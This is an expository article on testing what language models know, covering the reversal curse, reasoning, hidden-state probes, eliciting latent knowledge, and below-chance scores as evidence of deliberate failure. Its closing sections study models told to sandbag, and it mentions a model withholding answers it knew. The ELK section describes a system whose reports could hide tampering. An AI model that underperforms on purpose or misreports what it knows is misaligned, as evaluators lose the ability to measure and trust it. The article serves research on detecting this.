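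Even so, the definitions probably don't explain everything. According to the published figures, GPT-5 could supply the answer from the passage for nearly four out of five facts on which it failed the direct questions.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

A model might work out the answer from the passage without having stored the fact. To try to prevent this, Calderon and colleagues had a model reject answers that were easy to guess when they chose the facts. One example is the country in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", which a reader could name without knowing anything about Airlink. They also left out answers from the first sentence of an article.

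The tested names, dates and places were selected to be hard to guess, and the smallest model's results suggest that this mostly worked. Gemma 3 1B can write fluent text but had encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages seldom give the answer away to a model that has encoded little. A larger model could guess better because it has encoded more related facts. For example, a model that has encoded facts about many Scottish bassists needs fewer clues to guess Bobby Paterson. But guessing alone would have to succeed nearly 80% of the time to explain how often GPT-5 completed the passages after failing the direct questions, which seems implausible for facts this hard to guess.

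Extra text can also affect a model in ways that have little to do with the text's meaning. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied how 31 models choose between a fact they have memorised and a statement in the prompt that contradicts it. Unrelated prose could have the same effect as coherent supporting context, and the wording of the question alone could change a model's reliance on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. This is compatible with the finding that wording had no effect on average in WikiProfile, because those prompts contained no false statement to contradict the memorised fact. A useful control would be to put an unrelated passage of the same length before the question. If the model then does nearly as well as with the original passage, the improvement did not come from restoring the original context.

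### Oasis and the Boardwalk club

A model that has learned that A is B often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure called the reversal curse. This is why a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis but not name Oasis when asked about the club.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem by training models on facts about invented celebrities, whom the models could not have read about before. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others. When the name had come first in training, a model could not produce it from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

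Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace this to the way models learn by predicting the next token. The probability that two names occur together can be broken down in either order:

p(Oasis, Boardwalk) = p(Oasis) × p(Boardwalk | Oasis) = p(Boardwalk) × p(Oasis | Boardwalk)

The vertical bar means "given". The two products are equal, so someone who knew all the probabilities on one side could calculate those on the other. But a sentence that mentions *Oasis* before *Boardwalk* trains the model only to predict *Boardwalk* from *Oasis*. Kitouni and colleagues found that using larger models did not solve the problem, but training models to predict tokens in many different orders reduced it considerably.

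Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a failure of recall. They reason that a model with no reverse link between the club and the band should struggle with reverse questions in any format. But they found that nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions only when they had to produce the answer, not when they could pick it from four options. The table shows the share of encoded facts on which each of four models, answering without thinking, passed both wordings.

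| Model | Open, direct | Open, reverse | Four options, direct | Four options, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 76.8% | 94.0% | 90.1% |

Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones in the multiple-choice format. The results for the Gemini models in the table are less clear. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were so close to perfect that there was little room for a difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored about four points lower on reverse questions.

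The researchers also checked whether they had caused the pattern by selecting encoded facts, since the encoding questions have the same answers as the direct questions. The pattern remained when they included all the facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

These checks don't rule out a simpler explanation. When a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk club lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from Oasis, recall that the band first played at the Boardwalk, and match this to the question. It needs only the link it learned in training, from the band to the club. A good score on such questions shows that the model has the information, but not that it has stored a link from the club to the band.

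The distractors may also have been easier to reject in the reverse questions. The direct question about Love and Money asks which bassist formed the band with three former members of Friends Again, and two of those members are among the wrong options. The reverse question asks which band the bassist, Paterson, formed with them, and one wrong option is Friends Again, which the question rules out. This is only one of 2,150 facts, but distractors that the researchers matched by type and theme could still differ in how tempting they were.

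Other evidence suggests that models store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with methods meant to overcome the reversal curse. The models could answer in reverse only if training had made them predict the item that normally comes first. Their hidden states looked more like two entries, one for each direction, than a single shared fact.

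GPT-5's scores are consistent with this. It passed both the direct and the reverse questions for about 65% of encoded facts. If passing one kind were independent of passing the other, the figure would be 61% (0.83 × 0.74). The highest possible figure was 74%, if the model had passed the direct questions on every fact where it passed the reverse ones.

When a model does answer a reverse question about a real fact, it may have read the fact in that order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the web probably contains the most common facts in both directions. According to *RECALL* (2025), repeated phrases in training text can also lead a model from later words back to earlier ones. For example, an article that names the band Oasis, then the Boardwalk club, then Oasis again also trains the model to predict the band after the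 club.

The reversal curse is therefore a recall failure in Tulving's sense. The information that connects Oasis to the Boardwalk is available, but the name of the club is a poor cue for it. The multiple-choice results are good evidence for this, but only weak evidence for the stronger claim by Calderon and colleagues that models are aware of the association in both directions.

### Why does thinking help with a single fact?

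Thinking helped most on the questions that were hardest to answer without it. On encoded facts, it raised GPT-5's score by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from nine points to two. It also helped more with rare facts than popular ones. This is surprising at first, because a question about where a band first played has no steps to reason through.

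One plausible reason that thinking helps with reverse questions is that it lets a model turn them around. When asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, the model can list Manchester bands and try to recall where each one first played. This goes from band to venue, the direction in which the model learned the fact.

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistent with thinking on, giving a higher share of right answers to the same question. This suggests that thinking does more than produce varied answers, one of which is right by luck. Thinking also recovered far more of the encoded facts (40–65%) than of the facts that were not encoded (5–20%). The researchers take this as evidence that thinking helps models find what they have stored. But the facts that were not encoded may also have been harder to work out, because a model that lacks a fact may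 lack related ones too. The recovery figures also need to be compared with a second try without thinking, like the matched retry that Xia and colleagues used.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause more directly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, sampling up to 100 answers per question from each model. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, often by more with many tries than with one. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the harder set, thinking nearly doubled that share in some cases. Thinking therefore brought out answers that the models would otherwise almost never have given. It did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

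#### Meaningless text

One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-try accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra tokens for further computation, regardless of their content. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

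The model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its real reasoning, so filler gave most of the benefit on a single try. The content of the reasoning mattered more over many tries, where filler never matched real reasoning.

A 100-word passage gives the model more tokens to compute over than a short question does, and some of its benefit could come from the extra tokens. This is another reason to compare WikiProfile's passages with unrelated text of the same length.

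#### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether recalling related facts helps. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it that list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king. By listing the kings, the model had in effect written its own version of the passage that Calderon and colleagues supplied, with the earlier kings serving as context for the next.

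The lists may sometimes have supplied the answer as well as context. The researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but they left other mentions of the answer in place. If the answer's name remained in the list, the model only had to select it, which is closer to recognition than to recall.

A model can also invent the facts it uses as cues. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71% of the time when all the facts were correct, and 32% of the time when at least one was false. Models get more facts and more answers wrong on harder questions, which explains much of this difference. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still right less often, but the difference was much smaller. This does not prove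 that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since an attempt that starts badly may produce both.

Selecting only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This requires checking the facts, which was done by web search in this study. A researcher who uses a model's thinking to look for latent knowledge should keep the search results away from that model, because otherwise a right answer would not show that the model had stored the fact.

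## Do memory tests and probes of internal states agree?

Recognition tests, hints and restored context all rely on a model's output. A probe reads the model's hidden states instead, so it provides a separate check on whether the model stores a fact. The two methods agree fairly well once the output test corrects for the model's response threshold. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the remaining differences.

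### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, set out and named the general problem. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show after any series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video, the system must have some information about the tampering. The problem is how to get the system to report this information.

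Training the system to answer questions about simple cases, where people can tell what happened, may not make it answer honestly about hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different "reporters" would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers are the same whenever people judge the video correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator fits the data better than the translator does.

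A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness. This matters more for questions nobody can check than for trivia, such as who wrote a book, which a researcher can look up.

### How a probe reads a hidden state

To build a probe, a researcher gives a model many questions, each followed by a right or a wrong answer. For each answer, the researcher records the hidden state at the last token in one of the model's layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in this state, h, by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

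p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w·h + b)])

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. The weights determine how the probe ranks answers, and therefore its sensitivity, while b only moves its threshold.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used an even simpler version. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. A probe trained on the same 50 questions did about equally well.

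Such a direction can measure different things, depending on which examples are compared to find it. When Armstrong and colleagues compared questions followed by right answers with questions followed by no answer, the direction mostly measured whether an answer was present. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, using this direction to choose answers gave the right option for only 27.6% of questions in ARC, a school science test, compared with 66.5% for the direction found by comparing right and wrong answers.

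### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote out each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded both hidden states. From each "Yes" state they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states, and they did the same for "No", so that the word itself would no longer separate the two groups. Then they trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, that made this sum as small as possible:

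[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero only when one of them is zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. The formula doesn't determine which group of answers is true, so the researchers chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time on average. Moving the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often raised this to 67.2%, and the search reached 71.2%. Correcting the threshold therefore accounts for about half of the search's advantage over the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

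The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The search was still 83.8% accurate when it used UnifiedQA's hidden states.

#### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can divide the questions into any two groups, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 in one group and the reverse in the other. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe gets a perfect score even if the groups have nothing to do with truth.

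The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes now did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many of them detected with perfect accuracy which word was in the prompt.

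In a more realistic version, each prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is close to the human simulator, since the probes pick up what somebody believes rather than what is true.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, explains the weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, their wording. The search then finds truth only if truth is the next most prominent difference.

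Researchers looking for factual knowledge now usually train probes on labelled answers, but these probes don't generalise well either. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, could tell from the hidden states at the answer's tokens whether the answer was true, but their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction learned from ARC transferred to similar subjects in MMLU but not to TruthfulQA. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for the different tests were nearly at right angles. A probe can therefore fail because it was trained on the wrong kind of question, even if the model has the fact.

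### Ranking a thousand answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues put probes and output measures on the same scale. They gave every candidate answer to a question a score, and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The score can come from the model's output or from a probe of its internal states. The model counts as having hidden knowledge if K is higher with the probe than with any of the three output scores tested: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

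The researchers used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of facts that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label and a product's maker. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples per question, and another model graded them. The researchers added the official right answer if the model hadn't produced it. Most of the wrong answers came from the model itself, which made them hard distractors.

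One question for Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows the scores.

| Answer | Right? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
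| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Plain probability ranks *Volvo* above three of the wrong answers and *Volvo Buses* above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1. K is a score on a two-option forced-choice test in which each pair is one question and the answer with the higher score is chosen.

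The probe gave all six answers a probability below 0.5, so on a yes/no test it would have rejected the right ones along with the wrong ones.

For a single question, K is the same as the AUC, except that a tie counts as a loss instead of half a win. But researchers usually calculate the AUC over a whole dataset, which Gekhman and colleagues stress is a different measurement. K only compares answers to the same question, while a dataset-wide AUC also compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, so a probe can get a high AUC just by detecting which questions are easy.

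The probe gave a higher K than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, and Llama's gap was small largely because P(True) did so well on that model. The models could therefore judge answers better than they could produce them, which fits the results of recognition tests.

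For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. This group includes the 9% of questions where the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it. The figure drops to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the official answer a probability below 1%.

Probes are of limited practical help when the right answer is missing from the sampled answers, because a probe can only select from the answers it is given. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and it would have been 32.0% if the missing right answers had been among the samples.

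### Right answers below the top choice

A model may give a wrong answer while still assigning a high probability to the right one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia. When they tested Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions, its most probable token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its five most probable tokens did 57.9% of the time.

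These figures probably overstate what the model knows, because a token counted as a match if it shared any three consecutive letters with the answer. The end of *Ethiopia* would match *Olympia*. Accidental matches become more likely as the list of tokens gets longer. That may be why, with 100 tokens, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% on questions about popular books and the much larger Llama-3-70B only 44.2%.

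Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing. They used a prompt that allowed the models to answer "unsure", then blocked the tokens for that reply. On the best-known general facts, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 9.8% to 13.6%. For some questions, then, the models could produce the right answer but had a high threshold for giving it. Llama-3-8B's gain is still far smaller than the jump from 17.2% to 57.9% would suggest.

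The 2026 hint experiments by Sok and colleagues support the same conclusion, because giving the model the correct first token helped most when the model had already ranked that token just below its top choice.

### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where a right answer is lost between a model's hidden states and its output. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B lists of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, although only half followed. Yet a probe of its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument the probe had not been trained on.

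Most of this information had also reached the output. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" separated the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But "YES" always had the higher score, and the average difference was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change. The model therefore had good sensitivity but a criterion that was far too low.

Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold by one fixed amount, which they chose using other forms of argument, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples also worked mainly by moving the threshold, since the AUC barely changed (0.880 without them, 0.893 with them).

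They repeated the comparison with larger models and with a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model must judge where the ant ends up.

| Task and model | Model's answers | Output scores (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-0.6B | Always yes | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 93.2% right | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 84.8% right | 0.980 | 0.989 |
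| Short paths, Qwen3-0.6B | Always yes | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Long paths, Qwen3-0.6B | Always yes | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The 0.6B model's behaviour was equally useless in each case, but for different reasons. In the logic task, its output already contained the verdict, but a bad threshold kept it from showing in the answers. On short paths, the hidden states held clearly more information than the output did. On long paths, neither held much. The 8B model's accuracy in the logic task was lower because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

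Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. This is well supported for their logic task, but a shifted threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. That paper's measure, K, depends only on how answers to the same question rank, so moving the threshold would not change it. The logic task also supplies the premises in the prompt, so the model has to work out an answer rather than remember a fact.

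### Would a better prompt have been enough?

A model has hidden knowledge, as *Inside-Out* defines it, only if the probe beats every possible output score. Gekhman and colleagues could test only three. They used one wording of each question and did not optimise the prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap between the probe and the output scores.

A scoring method that underrates a model's output can also make the gap look larger than it is. Armstrong and colleagues reported that their direction beat the model's output by up to 32 points on ARC and MMLU. But they scored the output by the probability of each option's text, which penalises oddly phrased answers. A model might do much better on the same questions by choosing a lettered option. The October 2026 version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

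Researchers could retest the questions in *Inside-Out* that the models never answered correctly by giving the answer's first letter, restoring the original passage, letting the model reason first, or offering the right answer alongside the model's own wrong ones. If any of these worked, the probe would have found a retrieval failure in Tulving's sense, because the fact was available but not accessible from the plain question. If all of them failed, it would be more plausible that the model cannot express the fact, although another prompt might still succeed.

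A small gap between the probe and the output scores may well remain. In the logic task, the probe's advantage was only 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model, but both differences were statistically significant. The 4B model gave the wrong answer on 82 conclusions, and the probe gave the right one on 63% of them.

### Could the probe have learned the answer itself?

A probe trained on questions about who wrote other books has no way to store who wrote the book in a test question. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that the probe did not train on a test couple with the names swapped. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference, which also suggests that the probe was not storing facts.

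The probe could still learn what right answers tend to look like. The right answers in its training data were greedy answers that exactly matched the official wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The answers the researchers added to the test were also in the official wording, so a probe that had learned to prefer neatly written names would have had an advantage. But the probe can't merely have learned to prefer probable answers, because the added ones were extremely improbable.

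One way to check is to remove or replace the question and see how well the probe still works. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic task, the probe's AUC fell from 0.962 but was still 0.817, so it had relied heavily on whether a conclusion sounded plausible by itself. But when the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so that part of the signal did depend on the argument. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

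Question difficulty can also inflate a probe's score. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was at most about three percentage points better than features of the question at predicting whether answers would be right. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output measures raised the AUC by only 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the output measures were already nearly perfect.

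But K compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which is a different task from predicting which questions a model will get right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the two tasks. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states gave little information beyond question difficulty when the author compared answers across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' choice to compare answers within each question.

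### When the verdicts differ

If a model can give an answer that a probe missed, its behaviour is better evidence of what it knows. The probe may have read the wrong layer or token, or the information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A probe also reads only what the model has computed so far. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-0.6B scored 90.2% on the logic task, about the same as the 89.8% that a probe scored using its hidden states before any reasoning.

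If the probe succeeds and the model fails, the information is in the hidden states, but the model may not be able to use it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes probes that can read the approximate size of a written number, although models have trouble deciding whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. A probe alone shows only a correlation, so to show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's confidence.

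Some disagreements come from how researchers score the probe. *LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains by the average probability that a probe gives to right answers. Like a hit rate reported without a false-alarm rate, this score ignores how the probe rates wrong answers. In the Volvo example the score would be only 0.27, though the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one. A probe that gave 0.9 to every answer, right or wrong, would score 0.9.

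## Does scoring below chance show that a model is failing on purpose?

A score far below chance is evidence that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a person who is only guessing will almost never score so low. Clinical neuropsychologists use this to catch people who pretend to have lost their memory, with tests called symptom validity tests or, more recently, performance validity tests. Unlike a probe, these tests require only the answers, so researchers can also use them on models whose hidden states they cannot see.

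### Twenty questions about a murder

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a 29-year-old man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing of it. Forensic scientists had reconstructed the killing, and nobody had told him or his lawyer the details, so he could be tested on them. The test began as 25 two-option questions, such as how many times he had stabbed her in the chest and how many in the neck. Ten forensic psychologists picked the more plausible answer to each question, and five questions were dropped because their two options were not equally plausible. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

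Someone who guesses will get at least 14 of 20 wrong 5.8% of the time, so this result just misses the usual 5% threshold. The 5.8% is not the chance that his amnesia was genuine, which also depends on how common feigning is and how often feigners score this low.

*The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues, 2019) describes a clearer case. A 64-year-old man charged with murdering his wife took a memory test with a list of 20 words. He recalled four of them, but when he had to pick each word from a pair, he chose only three correctly. Guessing produces a score that low about once in 800 tests.

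### How low is low enough?

The chance that a guesser gets at most k of n questions right is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k

Here p is the chance of guessing one question correctly, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 50 two-option questions, guessing gets 25 right on average. The chance of scoring 19 or fewer by guessing is 5.9%, and the chance of scoring 18 or fewer is 3.2%, so 18 is the highest score that counts as below chance at the 5% level.

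With 500 ten-option questions, a guesser averages 50 right, and the cut-off is 38.

| Test | Average from guessing | Below chance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, two options | 25 (50%) | 18 or fewer (36%) |
| 50 questions, ten options | 5 (10%) | 1 or none (2%) |
| 500 questions, ten options | 50 (10%) | 38 or fewer (7.6%) |

More options leave less room below chance. Someone who avoids every right answer scores 50 points below chance on a two-option test but only 10 points below on a ten-option test. In standard deviations, the distance from chance to zero is

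√(np / (1 − p))

If a model guesses on all n questions, its expected score is √n standard deviations above zero when each question has two options, and √n/3 when each has ten. A ten-option test therefore needs nine times as many questions to leave the same room for scoring below chance. For example, 500 ten-option questions leave about as much room as 56 two-option ones.

A model that scores at chance may still know the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 62 of 129 two-option questions right while withholding answers it knew, and only a score of 54 or lower would have been significantly below chance.

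### How often do people who feign score below chance?

In laboratory studies, below-chance scores identify 40–60% of people who feign, and about 95% of honest people pass (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). Suppose that half of feigners and 5% of honest people score below the cut-off. If half of the people tested are feigning, 91% of those below the cut-off are feigners, but if only one in ten is feigning, 53% are.

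Such low scores seem to be less common in clinics. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) says that only a small proportion of patients score below chance, and that too few data exist on how this proportion varies between groups.

Clinicians therefore usually set the pass mark well above chance, on tests so easy that even people with severe brain injuries do well. The Test of Memory Malingering shows people 50 drawings and then asks them to pick each one from a pair. Anyone who scores below 45 fails, though guessing would score only about 25. According to the Institute of Medicine, cut-offs like this typically catch 50–60% of people who aren't trying their best and pass 90–95% of those who are. But some people fail for other reasons. Among people with conditions such as epilepsy or schizophrenia who have no known reason to fail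 on purpose, 11–30% still fail.

This is one reason clinicians combine tests. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) advises against concluding from a single failed test that someone is feigning, unless the score is significantly below chance. Using several tests also makes a below-chance score more likely, as *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) found among 1,032 people examined in a forensic practice.

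The pattern of answers can reveal feigning even when the total score does not. Orthey and colleagues had 73 students pretend to be red-green colour-blind and pick the green square from a pair 100 times. All the students said afterwards that they had mixed right and wrong answers. In the standard version of the test, their total scores were indistinguishable from guessing (AUC 0.53). But people who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often, and counting the switches separated the students from simulated guessers with an AUC of 0.69. Counting switches did not work reliably in a second version of the test that also varied how faint the colours were.

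### Three small models told to do badly

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning.

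Every model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. The first was a plain request to answer. The second was to underperform deliberately, as if the model were a much weaker one. The third was a warning that the test was important and that people would scrutinise the answers. The fourth had three versions, each used for about a third of the questions: answer like a struggling student, disagree with the consensus, or pick the option least likely to be correct.

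Cacioli preregistered that the experiment would succeed if models told to underperform scored significantly below chance in at least three of the 12 combinations of three models and four subjects. To allow for the 12 tests, the significance threshold for each was 1% divided by 12. By the binomial formula, a model had to give 29 or fewer right answers out of 500 (5.8%) to meet that threshold.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law. The table shows each model's average score across the four subjects.

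| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Underperform | 43% | 26% | 39% |
| Answer like a struggling student | 44% | 39% | 44% |
| Disagree with the consensus | 38% | 16% | 34% |
| Pick the least likely option | 6% | 21% | 5% |

Only Llama clearly did worse when told to underperform. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before on 61–89% of questions, depending on the subject. We can therefore learn little from their results about whether a model that underperforms will score below chance.

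#### Favoured letters

Llama underperformed by favouring certain answer letters. When it answered normally, it used the ten letters about equally often. When told to underperform, it chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%. In physics, its accuracy fell by 22.7 points on questions whose right answer was A, but rose by 32.7 points on those whose right answer was E.

A model that picks letters regardless of the question will score about 10% if the right answers are spread evenly over the ten positions. If it still answers some questions properly, it will score above 10%. Picking letters this way can therefore lower a model's score towards chance, but not below it.

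### Asked for the least likely answer

When Qwen was asked for the least likely option, its score on economics fell to 2.4%. Phi's lowest score was 3.0%, on both psychology and economics. Cacioli concludes that these two models can avoid right answers, but that telling them to underperform doesn't make them do so.

Cacioli also writes that these low scores would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but only half of them would. Each score is based on about 167 questions because each version of the instruction covered a third of the set. By the binomial formula, only the four scores of 3.0% or less pass the corrected threshold. The two scores of 5.4% miss it, Phi's 8.4% on law is within the range of guessing, and Qwen's 12.0% on law is above chance. Across all four subjects combined, both models still score clearly below chance.

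Qwen's low score on physics also suggests that it had partial knowledge. When answering normally, it got 33.8% right, so by the guessing formula it knew 26% of the answers. If it had avoided those answers and guessed on the other questions, it would have scored about 7.4%. It scored 3.0%, so it must also have avoided many right answers that it could not pick out when asked to. Signal detection theory predicts this. With a d′ of 1, picking the option with the most evidence gets 34% of ten-option questions right, and picking the option with the least evidence gets 1.5% right.

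But a model can score below chance by picking unlikely options, without knowing which option is right. If one of the ten options in each question is absurd, a model that always chooses it will score zero. On a two-option test, recognizing the wrong answer also identifies the right one, which is why clinicians prefer that format. On MMLU-Pro, a model may be able to avoid some right answers without using the question, since Chandak and colleagues found that a small model could score 23% from the options alone.

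### Does the model follow the letter or the answer?

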